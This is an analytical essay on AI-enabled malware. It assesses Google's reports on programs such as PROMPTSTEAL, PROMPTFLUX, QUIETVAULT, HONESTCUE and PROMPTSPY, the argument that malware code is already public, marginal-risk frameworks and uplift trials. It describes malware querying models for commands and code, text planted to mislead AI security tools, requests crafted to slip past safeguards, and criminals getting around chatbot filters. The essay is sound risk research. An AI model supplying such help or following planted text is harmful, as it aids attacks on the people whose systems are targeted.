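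Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* accurately presented the case as AI-generated malware in a real intrusion. Huntress's own account was less consistent. Early on, Huntress wrote that "AI isn't changing the game by any means" in this incident and described the script as noisy and making no attempt to hide. By the end, it warned that AI lets unsophisticated attackers generate "highly capable, evasive tooling".

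A sensible position between those statements is that a clumsy new script may get past products that check for known files, even if it sets off those that monitor behaviour. Security products instantly recognise popular network-mapping tools but have no record of a script that a chatbot wrote that morning. The attacker still got in with a stolen password and used an ordinary hacking tool for part of the job, so the model sped up or replaced one step of a familiar kind of theft.

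### Google's five programs, and how people described them

On 5 November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group published the report behind most later talk of "AI-powered malware". In the summary, the group said that attackers no longer used AI only to be more productive and were now "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". The same day, the technology news site Ars Technica published a rebuttal, *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025), and also called the programs "easily detected" in the headline.

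The announcement and the headline can't both be right, and readers could check them against the table of five programs in Google's own report.

| Program | What it does | Where AI comes in | Google's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Gives an attacker remote control of a computer | Contains text meant to mislead security tools that use AI | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Installs itself behind a decoy and tries to spread to other drives | Asks Gemini to rewrite its code | Experimental |
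| PROMPTLOCK | Encrypts files for ransom | Has a model write the scripts it runs | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Collects documents and details about the computer | Asks a model for the commands to do so | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Steals software developers' access keys | Uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for more secrets | Observed in operations |

PROMPTSTEAL is the most important of the five because it had a known user and a known target. APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. Ukraine's national cyber response team, CERT-UA, had already identified it in July 2025 under the name LAMEHUG. The security monitoring company Splunk reported that it arrived in emails posing as official documents. While the program pretended to generate images, it sent requests to an open-weight Qwen model hosted on the website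 Hugging Face. It ran the commands it received without checking them, then sent the results to the attackers.

Splunk wrote that LAMEHUG adapts its behaviour in real time to avoid detection, which seems to overstate what the program did. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, it contained prewritten requests for the same few tasks: describing the computer and copying documents from certain folders. The model might word the commands differently each time, which could defeat a search for exact text, but the requests already specified what to steal. A competent programmer could have put the commands straight into the program, which would then have worked without an outside website or access keys that were probably stolen. However, Google saw new versions with extra disguises, so APT28 presumably thought the program was worth developing.

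QUIETVAULT stole access keys for two services that programmers use to store and share code, and posted them in public online folders where the thieves could collect them. Neither step needed AI. The malware then used whatever AI assistant the victim had installed to search for other secrets, which was clever because the attacker needed no account with a model provider. The number of extra secrets the assistant found is unknown.

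The programs that sounded most futuristic were experimental. The part of PROMPTFLUX that asked Gemini for new code was called "Thinking Robot", and one version of the program was supposed to rewrite itself completely every hour. But in the code that Google examined most closely, the developer had switched off the function that would have installed the new version. Google's analysts said the program could not compromise a victim's device and was not in use in the wild.

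Researchers at New York University's engineering school, NYU Tandon, built PROMPTLOCK as a proof of concept, and the security firm ESET at first mistook it for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. Google labels it a proof of concept in its table, but the table appears in a section about threat actors developing new AI capabilities, so a hurried reader could easily count PROMPTLOCK as a fifth criminal program.

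#### Where the warning went further than the table

Google announced that AI-enabled malware was being used in active operations. That is true of PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, but it fits FRUITSHELL only loosely, because FRUITSHELL was designed to fool other people's AI and, according to the table, did not use a model itself.

Google's first key finding named PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL together as the first malware to use language models while running. It credited "these tools" with generating scripts, disguising their own code and creating malicious functions on demand. As the table shows, Russian spies had used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, but it didn't rewrite itself. PROMPTFLUX was meant to rewrite itself but couldn't infect anyone. Someone reading the finding quickly could conclude that the spies were using self-rewriting malware. Google did add that the technology was "still nascent",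 but the combined description spread more widely than that qualification.

Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) presented both programs as part of what Google's researchers said was the first known case of hackers using AI-powered malware in a real attack, but only PROMPTSTEAL fits that description. CivAI, a group that warns the public about AI risks, picked out PROMPTFLUX in *Google found real examples of AI-powered malware* as one of the most interesting examples because it used AI "to constantly rewrite its own source code". That phrase describes what the malware's author intended it to do. CivAI did acknowledge, as many warnings do not, that malware commonly disguised its code already.

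NYU Tandon went further, writing that Google's findings confirmed attackers were creating malware similar to PROMPTLOCK that could "operate autonomously". No other entry in the table comes close to autonomous ransomware. The university has an interest in showing that its research anticipated a real threat.

#### Where the rebuttal went further than the table

The Ars Technica headline makes three claims about all five programs, and the table doesn't support any of them.

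The first problem is that it calls them "AI-developed". Google selected these programs for how they used or targeted AI once they were running, and the table doesn't show who or what wrote them. PROMPTFLUX would still belong there even if a human had written all of it. Here a sceptic has confused malware written by AI with malware that calls an AI model when it runs.

The headline's claim that the five programs "fail to work" is true of PROMPTFLUX but not of PROMPTSTEAL, which carried out its commands and sent the results to its operators. The table lists two others as "observed in operations," which means that somebody used them in a real attack. That is a low standard, since it doesn't measure how much the attackers stole, but a program that attackers are using is still different from one that doesn't function.

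Whether the programs are "easily detected" is harder to settle, because Google's table has no detection rates. The best figures come from Martin Kraemer of the security training company KnowBe4, who told Assured Intelligence (2025) that more than a third of the leading scanners on VirusTotal detected PROMPTLOCK and more than half detected QUIETVAULT. Kraemer concluded that they would have "limited to no impact" on defenders for the time being. He may be right, but the same figures mean that up to two thirds of the scanners missed PROMPTLOCK and up to half missed QUIETVAULT. These scanners mostly inspect files, though, and a company's own security software may also catch a program by its behavior. The figures therefore fit several conclusions, and "easily detected" isn't the most natural one.

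Tony Gee, another expert quoted by Assured Intelligence, dismissed PROMPTFLUX because "Gemini doesn't know how to evade AV" (antivirus software). Google agrees that the program doesn't work, but PROMPTFLUX doesn't show whether Gee's explanation is right, because its author had switched off the function that would have used Gemini's suggestions. The program also called Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model that was already out of date in mid-2025. Even if that model couldn't help malware evade antivirus software, later ones might.

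Hutchins has a better argument against worrying about programs like PROMPTFLUX. He told Expel that criminals can already buy tools that disguise malware automatically and work very well, so criminals have little reason to adopt "a worse version of an existing technology just because it uses AI". His argument is weakest on price, because the ransomware seller Anthropic described wanted $1,200 for a disguising tool, while a few queries to a model cost almost nothing. If models became as good at this as the commercial tools, criminals would have a reason to switch, even though the resulting malware would be no harder to detect than today's.

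The subtitle's claim that the results "fail to impress" is fair, because the three programs in use did familiar things, one of the two experiments couldn't infect anybody, and the other came from a university. The text of ITPro's *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware* matched the table most closely, reporting that some of the programs were currently ineffective and that Google warned this could change. Oddly, its headline attributed a reassurance to Google, whose announcement described a new phase of AI abuse and contained hardly any reassurance.

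### HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY

Google Threat Intelligence Group has since described two more programs that call a model while they run. HONESTCUE, which it first saw in September 2025, is a downloader, a small program that fetches and starts other malware. It prompts Gemini to write the code that does the fetching, then runs that code in memory to leave less evidence on the disk. Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that the requests look innocent by themselves. Many legitimate programs download a file and open it, so there is little in them to trigger a refusal. The most useful lesson from HONESTCUE is probably that such requests are a problem for safeguards that judge each one separately.

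A single account had uploaded the HONESTCUE samples to VirusTotal, with small changes from one to the next, and the developer was testing delivery through Discord, a chat service. In their February 2026 report, Google's analysts said they suspected the developer was one person or a small group with limited technical skill, still at the proof-of-concept stage. They had not connected HONESTCUE to any known attackers, and they reported no victims.

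Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 report explicitly distinguished HONESTCUE, which used a model to write its next stage, from PROMPTFLUX, which used one to update itself. The group's May report instead described HONESTCUE as asking Gemini for ways to modify and disguise itself. That wording almost exactly matches Google's earlier description of PROMPTFLUX, so this looks like an editing mistake. It is a small one, but it shows how easy it is to confuse these programs, even for the analysts who discovered them.

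PROMPTSPY is a backdoor for Android phones that ESET first identified. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen, and Gemini returns instructions on where to tap or swipe. Early reports mentioned only one use, keeping the malicious app from closing. When Google examined the program, it found that the operators could supply other goals separately, so the same method might work for many tasks. Button positions vary from phone to phone, and a conventional program needs them in advance. A model that can read the screen avoids this problem, so AI seems useful here for something that would be tedious to program by hand.

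Google presented PROMPTSPY as a sign of a shift towards "autonomous attack orchestration", in which programs act without human supervision. The evidence for that is mixed, because Gemini chose the individual taps but the operators set the goal and could restart the program remotely. Several of PROMPTSPY's more harmful features did not use AI. It could record the victim's unlock pattern and replay it, and it placed an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button so that pressing the button did nothing. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store and did not report how many phones, if any, the program had infected.

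### What the examples have in common

In the cases with real victims, AI mostly did something minor. It wrote filler code for CANFAIL, a few commands for PROMPTSTEAL and a list-making script for the intruder Huntress caught. Where AI had a larger role, as in EyeSpy, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTLOCK, the program was a demonstration or unfinished. Recorded Future likewise wrote that many announcements of the "first-ever AI malware" concerned narrow demonstrations with unclear real-world effects. Recorded Future (2026) reported that attackers in the first half of 2026 were still mainly using AI to improve existing malware and ways of working. Agent-run attacks do not fit this pattern, since the extortionist Anthropic described gave Claude a large role and had many victims.

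Most of the programs that called a model also depended on someone else's online service. Google could therefore disable the accounts behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY, although PROMPTSPY's developers had prepared for this by letting operators swap in new access keys. Malware that carried its own model would not have this weakness, but Recorded Future found no confirmed public example of it.

The sample also skews towards careless attackers, since careful ones can delete the signs that they used a model. The examples may therefore make AI-written malware look clumsier than it usually is.

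These examples are also getting old. WormGPT reportedly began with GPT-J, PROMPTFLUX called Gemini 1.5 Flash, and PROMPTSPY used a budget version of Gemini 2.5. All three models are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. If a program built on one of them did not work, that is good evidence against the headlines of its time, but we can infer little from it about what an attacker could build now.

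The table below matches each example to the most relevant of the four common warnings about AI: that it lets unskilled people make malware, speeds up attackers' work, helps malware escape detection, and lets attacks run without people.

| Example | Known use against victims | Warning it bears on | How well it supports the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMamba | None; demonstration | Escapes detection | Weakly. HYAS tested an unnamed product. |
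| EyeSpy | None; demonstration | Runs without people | Weakly. HYAS held parts back. |
| WormGPT | None documented, though it had paying customers | Unskilled people | Hardly at all for the original. A successor wrote a basic script. |
| FunkSec | Yes, but the number is doubtful | Unskilled people | Moderately |
| Ransomware built with Claude | None named | Unskilled people | Well for making malware, not for causing harm |
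| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Used in attacks on Ukrainian organisations | Escapes detection | Weakly. The attackers tried, with unknown success. |
| Script recovered by Huntress | One company | Unskilled people, and speed | Moderately, for one step of the attack |
| PROMPTFLUX | None | Escapes detection | Shows only what its author intended |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Used against Ukraine | Runs without people | Weakly. Its tasks were fixed in advance. |
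| PROMPTLOCK | None; university research | Runs without people | Shows what is possible, not what criminals do |
| QUIETVAULT | Used in real attacks | Runs without people | Moderately, for one search |
| HONESTCUE | None known | Escapes detection | Weakly. It was probably still a test. |
| PROMPTSPY | None reported | Runs without people | Moderately, for operating a phone |

Only one of these examples involves speed, and nobody measured it. Huntress knew that the intruder ran the script within minutes of logging in, but not how long he or she had spent on it beforehand or how long the job would have taken by hand. The Russian-speaking developer Anthropic reported, whose code reached VirusTotal within two hours, is a better case, though it also lacks a comparison. Yet even Hutchins told Expel that AI let him do what he already did "a little bit faster". The most believable of the four warnings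 has the fewest famous examples because when a skilled programmer saves a few days, there is no strange new program for a security company to name.

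## The objection that the same code is already available

Many people who think the risk is overstated accept that language models can write malware. They say this makes little difference, because anyone who wants malware can already find, rent or buy it.

Marcus Hutchins made this objection in *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime* (2023), posted on his blog, MalwareTech, a few months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that ChatGPT could produce code because it had learned from public code, so people who couldn't program had little need of it. They could find thousands of ready-made examples with a search engine, or have developers on hacking forums write malware to order. He mocked the warnings for imagining a novice who could design malware without knowing how to use Google. Getting around ChatGPT's filters also took time, and he usually found the same example faster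 by searching.

Some evidence now suggests that real novices behave as he expected. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025, reading more than 3,000 closely. Members with little skill got less use out of AI coding tools than out of ready-made scripts. In a smaller sample that ran to July 2026, forum members adopted Claude in large numbers, but mostly for ordinary programming, and newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. The forums are open to anyone, so the study provides little evidence about closed gangs or state hackers.

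Put as an argument, the objection has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People who want malware can already get it without a language model.
2. What they get elsewhere is about as useful to them as what the model would give them.
3. A lack of code is not what stops most would-be attackers.
4. So a model that writes malware causes few additional attacks, and restricting it prevents few.

Premise 1 is true for most common kinds of malware. The other two premises are harder to judge, and people who cite the first often assume they are true.

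### What was public before chatbots

Malware source code, which programmers can read and change, has been public for decades. *The MalSource Dataset* (2018) describes a collection of 456 samples from 1975 to 2016, which the researchers who assembled it believed was the largest in the literature. They wrote that reusing code had made it "exceedingly easy" for malware authors to produce new samples.

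Two years later, *SourceFinder* (Rokon, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reported a collection about 16 times as large. The researchers searched a public code-sharing site with 137 terms, retrieved about 97,000 projects, and trained a program that identified 7,504 of them as containing malware source code. In tests about 89% of its picks were correct, so several hundred of those projects probably didn't contain any. The collection was growing quickly, though the paper gives the rate as tenfold every four years in its summary and more than threefold in its list of results. The researchers were puzzled that anyone would publish malware openly. At least 18 of the malware authors seemed to be building a professional reputation, since they used the same names on security forums.

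Some of this code was published deliberately. In August 2015 a Turkish programmer, Utku Sen, published Hidden Tear, the first open-source ransomware for Windows, as what he called an educational project. In 2016 Mirai's creator released the code for Mirai, which takes over poorly protected cameras and routers and uses them to knock websites offline. Other code was leaked from ransomware gangs. The Record's *A ransomware source code leak spawned at least 10 'Babuk' imitators* reported that the Babuk gang's builder appeared online in June 2021. A builder is a program that produces customised copies of the ransomware with little or no development by the user. Babuk's source code followed in September. Criminals have also built on leaked code from LockBit, Conti and REvil, three of the best-known ransomware gangs.

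People who don't want to handle code can rent a service instead. According to Hughes and colleagues, criminals first sold each other tools that were hard to use, and a second market developed for help configuring them. Sellers then found it more profitable to offer the tool and the help together as a service. Since the 2000s, groups have specialised in different steps, such as breaking into networks and selling the access, or renting out networks of hijacked computers.

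Attackers also use products intended for defenders. Synacktiv, a French security company, investigated a ransomware attack that required no chatbot and described it in *PrideLocker*. The intruders used Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool that security testers use to imitate intruders, along with some custom tools and two ransomware programs. One of the ransomware programs most probably descended from the leaked Babuk code.

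### Marginal risk

The objection is a claim about marginal risk, which is the expected harm with a model minus the expected harm without it. If criminals can already get the same code elsewhere, a model's marginal risk can be close to zero even when they use it to write ransomware.

The best-known method for estimating marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It has six steps for estimating how much risk open-weight models add to the risk from closed models and older technology such as web search. They tried it out on the use of models to find software flaws automatically.

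1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they ranged from lone hackers to states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies could run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw wasn't enough.
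4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case where malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. They could use language models too, for example to improve their own testing tools.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The main assumption was that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, and would invest in using them.

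The paper concluded that the marginal risk was low, but this finding covers only the automated discovery of flaws. People sometimes cite it as a finding about cyber risk in general. The paper says that creating malware "requires separate analysis" and that researchers too often lump different cyber threats together.

Kapoor and colleagues criticise an earlier warning about malware by Seger and colleagues (2023), who discussed the threat only in very broad terms. Seger and colleagues didn't identify the attackers or compare open models with closed ones or with what people could find on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues found gaps in six of the seven misuse studies they examined, but added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. The lack of a comparison leaves the marginal risk unknown but doesn't show that it is low.

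Kapoor and colleagues' other worked case, fake sexual images of real people, counts against the view that a new tool adds little risk when existing tools can already do the same thing. People could make such images with Photoshop long before image generators, and one automated service had already produced more than 100,000 of them with simpler techniques. Kapoor and colleagues still judged the marginal risk of open image models considerable, because once somebody had adapted a model for the purpose and shared it, people without expertise could produce the images much more easily than with Photoshop.

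The finding about software flaws dates from February 2024 and needs redoing. Google has since reported a zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI, so step 4 would look different today, at least for models in general. The method's inventors also acknowledged that it doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks, so it isn't enough by itself to decide whether to release a model, and that it can't deal with kinds of misuse nobody has thought of yet.

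### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a ransomware attack. Without a model, 30% of them get working code, and 2% of those attack someone successfully. That makes 1,000 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 6 successful attacks. These figures are invented and serve only to show which ones matter.

| Invented situation | Get code working | Of those, succeed | Attacks | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
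| Code is hard to get, no model | 30% | 2% | 6 | |
| The model helps with code | 45% | 2% | 9 | 3 |
| The model helps with the rest of the attack | 30% | 4% | 12 | 6 |
| Public code already serves nearly everyone, no model | 95% | 2% | 19 | |
| The model helps with code | 97% | 2% | 19.4 | 0.4 |
| The model helps with the rest of the attack | 95% | 4% | 38 | 19 |

Hutchins is in effect arguing that the fifth row describes the real world. If public code already meets the needs of 95% of the people who want malware, even a model that writes excellent malware can add almost nothing by writing it, because few people are left to help.

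The last row shows why the availability of code, though a good reply to warnings about code, is a bad reply to warnings about agents. A model that helps with everything except code adds 19 attacks when code is easy to get, compared with 6 when it is scarce, because more people reach the next obstacle. So the easier it is to download malware, the more reason there is to worry about models that help attackers break in, move around a network or collect the money.

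The table also holds constant two things that a model could change, the number of people who try and the harm each attack does. If talk of AI hacking led another 500 people to try, with the same chance of success as the first 1,000, the original 6 attacks would become 9. The harm per attack would rise if a model helped a gang choose richer victims.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk as an absolute increase rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the example, doubling the success rate doubles the number of attacks in both cases, but adds 6 attacks in one and 19 in the other. Readers therefore can't infer much about harm from a laboratory result such as "50% more novices finished the task" unless they know how many novices there are and what happens to them next.

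### Compared with what?

"Without the model" could mean without any language model, or without this particular one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the first a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, and the second a post-AI baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

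The choice of baseline can decide the answer. Suppose one company's model has already raised the number of attacks from 6 to 9, and a rival is about to release a model that gives exactly the same help. Models of this kind add 3 attacks compared with the world before AI, but the rival's model adds none compared with the world as it is. Both figures are correct, and the second is the right one for measuring what would change if the rival alone held back. But once the rival's model is out, the first company can say the same about its own, so neither has a reason to restrict anything, even though there would be 3 fewer attacks if both did.

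Small increases in risk cause a similar problem. If each of 12 successive models adds half an attack to the total, the number doubles from 6 to 12, even though no model looks dangerous compared with its predecessor. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It endorses using marginal risk, since rules could otherwise be out of proportion to the danger, but says that somebody first has to set a tolerable level of overall risk. It also notes that the total needn't rise, because better defences could keep marginal risk low as models improve.

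*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers comparison with existing models especially unwise for open-weight releases, because nobody can withdraw them. If a developer fails to foresee that an open model will greatly help attackers, that model stays in the baseline permanently, and every later model looks harmless by comparison.

These are good objections to one way of using marginal risk, but they mostly don't undermine Hutchins's argument, because he was comparing ChatGPT with a pre-AI baseline of search engines and criminal markets. They apply much more strongly to developers who compare their models with each other's. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviews safety policies in which at least six developers do this.

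Few people have measured anything against any of these baselines. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. Uplift experiments do make this comparison, but there are few of them. For now, the best evidence on premises 2 and 3 comes from what criminals did with the code they already had.

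### Finding code and getting it to work

Attackers were slow to use Babuk's leaked code, even though it was public and anyone could use it. SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware* traced 10 ransomware families to the part of the code that attacks ESXi, software that runs many virtual servers on one physical machine. ESXi machines are valuable targets because locking one can disable all its virtual servers at once. Yet there were few signs of anyone adapting the leaked code until well into 2022, and the 10 families emerged between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023, roughly one to two years after the leak. SentinelOne admits that researchers pay less attention to such systems than to Windows, so some earlier use may have gone unnoticed.

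The leak still made a difference. SentinelOne concluded that the code let attackers go after ESXi systems when they might otherwise have lacked the expertise. A strict version of the objection would have predicted that the leak would add little, because ransomware gangs were already attacking ESXi and ransomware was already for rent. Groups with fewer resources tended to change the code the least. This fits the idea that weaker attackers can run public code but have trouble adapting it, a task language models are good at.

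Before chatbots, criminals paid for help with tools they had already bought, so having the tools can't have been enough. A chatbot can now provide some of that help cheaply and at any hour, for example by explaining error messages.

Hughes and colleagues quote a forum member who spent an hour looking for a script to fetch his emails and send him a list of their subject lines. He tried ten that he found online, and none did quite what he wanted. Then he asked ChatGPT, whose script worked the first time. The task was innocent and this is only one person's story, but it shows that a model can write the program a user needs when a search finds only programs written for other people's needs.

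Hutchins would answer that the user has to be able to tell whether the code works. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT for a program to steal the browser files that keep people logged in to websites. The program looked in the wrong place, handled the file format incorrectly and couldn't decrypt what it found. He spotted these mistakes because he was an experienced programmer, and he thought a novice would not have known why the program failed. That was a fair criticism of ChatGPT at the time, but a novice who downloads a broken program from the internet is in the same position, or a worse one, because they can't ask the download questions. The test therefore counts against premise 2 almost as much as it supports it. The test is also nearly four years old, and models now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

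The forum study is better evidence for his side because it is recent and concerns real users. Hughes and colleagues found no significant sign of novices successfully learning or building working tools with the uncensored chatbots that criminals sell. Forum members repeatedly told each other that AI helps people who can already program. One wrote that without basic knowledge you wouldn't know which part of the code had broken, and would struggle even to ask the model to fix it. The researchers argue that successful novices would have boasted or sold their methods, and that a market would have grown up around them. That is plausible, although someone with a profitable method also has a reason to keep it secret.

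However, the same forums were full of people asking how to get around the safeguards of mainstream models, and others reselling accounts. If ready-made malware were a perfect substitute for a chatbot, nobody would go to this trouble. Some of the interest was probably curiosity, and some came from people running scams or spam websites, so these posts are only weak evidence that members wanted something they couldn't download.

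Expel's 2026 article based on an interview with Hutchins takes a softer line than his blog post. It describes the change as "a lower floor, not a higher ceiling", meaning that more attackers can do more things more cheaply, but none can do anything fundamentally new. Expel thinks organisations with good basic security can manage this. That may well be true, but a lower floor is still marginal risk, like the increase from 30% to 45% in the invented example.

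### Whether code is what attackers lack

Premise 3 is a separate and probably better argument. Even a model that writes much better malware than a novice could find won't matter if something else is stopping the novice.

Hughes and colleagues argue that the criminal businesses they study are usually limited by something other than coding, which "was not a rate limiting step". Programming is a fairly marginal skill in these businesses, which depend more on organisation, such as managing customers, running servers and turning stolen goods into money without getting caught. After January 2026 the researchers saw a new kind of complaint from people who had finished an AI-assisted project and then couldn't make any money from it.

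Hutchins told Expel that attackers already controlled networks of hundreds of thousands or even millions of hijacked computers before AI, so "with malware, volume has never been the issue."

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and picked seven typical attack patterns, including malware. They used records of past breaches and experts' estimates of the effort each stage takes to find the bottlenecks in each pattern, the stages that are especially hard for the attacker. They argue that AI is most dangerous where it makes a formerly difficult stage easy. Their main example is discovering a zero-day vulnerability, which can take an expert months. By the same reasoning, a model that makes an easy stage slightly easier changes little, and writing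 the code for common malware is often an easy stage.

But working code is hard to get for some kinds of malware. Conti was one of the most professional ransomware gangs, with middle managers and a human resources department, yet leaked chats from around early 2021 show that it had trouble getting its ESXi ransomware to work. A working version appeared in April 2022. SentinelOne found similarities to the leaked Babuk code, suggesting that Conti may have borrowed from it, but could not prove this. If so, a lack of code held back a rich criminal organisation for about a year, until somebody else's code became public. Most discussion of premise 3 concerns novices attacking ordinary computers, but the people with the most to gain from a model's programming help may be competent gangs that want to attack unfamiliar systems.

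Malware development was common among the users Anthropic banned, but that doesn't show that code was their bottleneck, because people often get help with the part of a job that is easiest to hand over.

If premise 3 is right and the real obstacles are organisation, persistence and getting through a network, then models that help with those deserve more concern than models that write ransomware. Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using AI agents to run the logistics of cybercrime. In 2026 they found some, mostly about automating dull administration. If that work is what limits these businesses, automating it could matter more than any new kind of malware.

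### How long public code stays useful

Defenders can download public malware too. SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware* notes that the 2021 leak allowed researchers to release a free decryption tool about two months later. SentinelOne found later ransomware built from the leaked code partly by searching for an ungrammatical message that Babuk's programmers had left in it and the imitators had not removed.

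Free malware also tends to work less well than malware that is sold. According to Hughes and colleagues, forum members sell scripts while they work well and give them away once they become less effective. Sometimes the code is faulty from the start. Sen said he deliberately put weaknesses into Hidden Tear, which let him unlock files that criminals had encrypted with versions of it. *Understanding Crypto-Ransomware* found that several early ransomware programs had accidental flaws that let victims recover at least some of their files. The developers usually fixed these flaws in the next version, apparently after reading security researchers' reports, but a novice who had copied the earlier version would still have had the flawed code.

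The phrase "thousands of examples" overstates how much code an attacker can use, because many of the examples are old, broken, sabotaged or already detected by antivirus products. A model that could turn them into working code that those products don't detect would add something a search engine doesn't provide.

There are three reasons not to make too much of this. First, stale code often works anyway. Ransomware derived from Babuk appeared long after the leak, and Synacktiv found one example in a real attack, presumably because many victims had weak protection where it mattered. Second, criminals can already buy tools that disguise known malware, so a model should be compared with a paid service rather than a free download. Third, a model's output can also be stale, since it may use the common, easily caught techniques that Hutchins described to Expel.

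Some criminals doubt that chatbots can make old malware hard to detect again. One forum member posted a guide to having a chatbot disguise a program that antivirus products already recognised. A more experienced member mocked the guide, replying that threat analysts would have very little work to do if this was next-generation malware.

### Whether the objection proves too much

Almost all the knowledge in a language model was public before the model was trained, but a tool that repackages public knowledge can still do harm by making attacks easier. If public availability made such tools harmless, ransomware rental services would be harmless too, since their customers could in principle put the parts together themselves. Nobody thinks these services add nothing to the risk, because their whole business is saving criminals that work.

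Security companies' accounts of attacks show how making information easier to use can matter even when the information stays the same. The companies publish these detailed accounts so that defenders can prepare. Trend Micro's *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?* warns that with AI coding tools, even people who can't program can turn such accounts into "somewhat functional" code, which makes copycat campaigns easier. The accounts were just as public before these tools, but readers had to know how to program to do much with them.

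The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* attacks the idea of marginal risk as a way of saying that everyone else is doing it. It imagines a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is just as careless doesn't make the first one's behaviour acceptable. This is right about laboratories, but it is a poor comparison for malware that anyone can download, because a second careless laboratory roughly doubles the chance of a pandemic, while a second copy of a public program gives attackers nothing new. The comparison works better for models that give attackers help they can't easily get elsewhere, and for several companies that each release such a model and defend doing so by pointing to the others.

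Search engines, programming textbooks and translation software all save attackers effort, and hardly anyone wants to restrict them, so saving attackers effort can't be enough reason to restrict a tool. The case for restriction depends on how much effort the tool saves, for how many attackers, and how much everyone else would lose without it. Answering a request such as "write me basic ransomware" may save attackers very little effort, but blocking the request also takes very little away from legitimate users. Hughes and colleagues, who are among the strongest sceptics about AI and cybercrime, still want developers to keep their safeguards. They found that even safeguards people could get around added enough burden and annoyance to discourage large-scale use. By late 2024, forum members were complaining that a new way around the safeguards usually stopped working within a week.

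## Experiments on what a model adds

Researchers run two kinds of experiment on AI and hacking, and people in the debate often cite one as if it were the other. A capability test measures whether a model can produce something that works, such as a program that encrypts the files on a test machine. In an uplift trial, researchers give the same task to two similar groups of people, let only one group use the model, and compare the results.

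Only an uplift trial can test the objection that attackers could get the same code elsewhere. Suppose a model writes working ransomware in 90 out of 100 attempts on a capability test. That result would be the same whether novices with a search engine succeed 90% of the time, in which case the model adds nothing, or 10% of the time, in which case it adds a great deal.

### What the control group can use

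The result depends heavily on what resources the control group, the people without the model, can use. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the advantage a determined user gains from a model beyond what public documents, search engines and ordinary software provide. The control group therefore needs all of these, because almost any chatbot would look dangerous compared with people working from memory.

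In a malware trial, giving the control group only web search is probably too little, because real criminals can also download source code, ask for advice on forums and buy ready-made kits. Such a trial would test Marcus Hutchins's point about Google but not his point about hiring a developer on a forum. A control group without any AI also provides only a pre-AI baseline. For a post-AI baseline, researchers would have to give that group an older or open-weight model.

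Keeping AI away from the control group has also become difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, points out that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can use a chatbot at home after hours. Either would make the model look less useful than it is, because both groups would be getting AI help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers gave 153 laboratory novices laptops to use only during study hours, and blocked language models for the control group on the laptops and the network.

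Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift by dividing the performance of people with the model by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If some people succeed with the model and nobody does without it, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has given people an ability they didn't have. They also want researchers to test the model alone, to find out whether the people contributed anything.

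### Meta's trial in 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early uplift trial in which Meta tested how much Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model, helped people hack. Meta recruited 62 of its employees. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and the rest had technical jobs outside security. Each volunteer first spent an hour trying to break into a simulated target hosted by Hack The Box, using search engines but no language model. They then spent an hour on a different target of similar difficulty and were encouraged to use Llama. The researchers counted how many phases of the break-in each person completed and timed each phase.

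With Llama, novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer and saved less than two minutes. None of these differences was statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced them. No novice finished every phase of either exercise.

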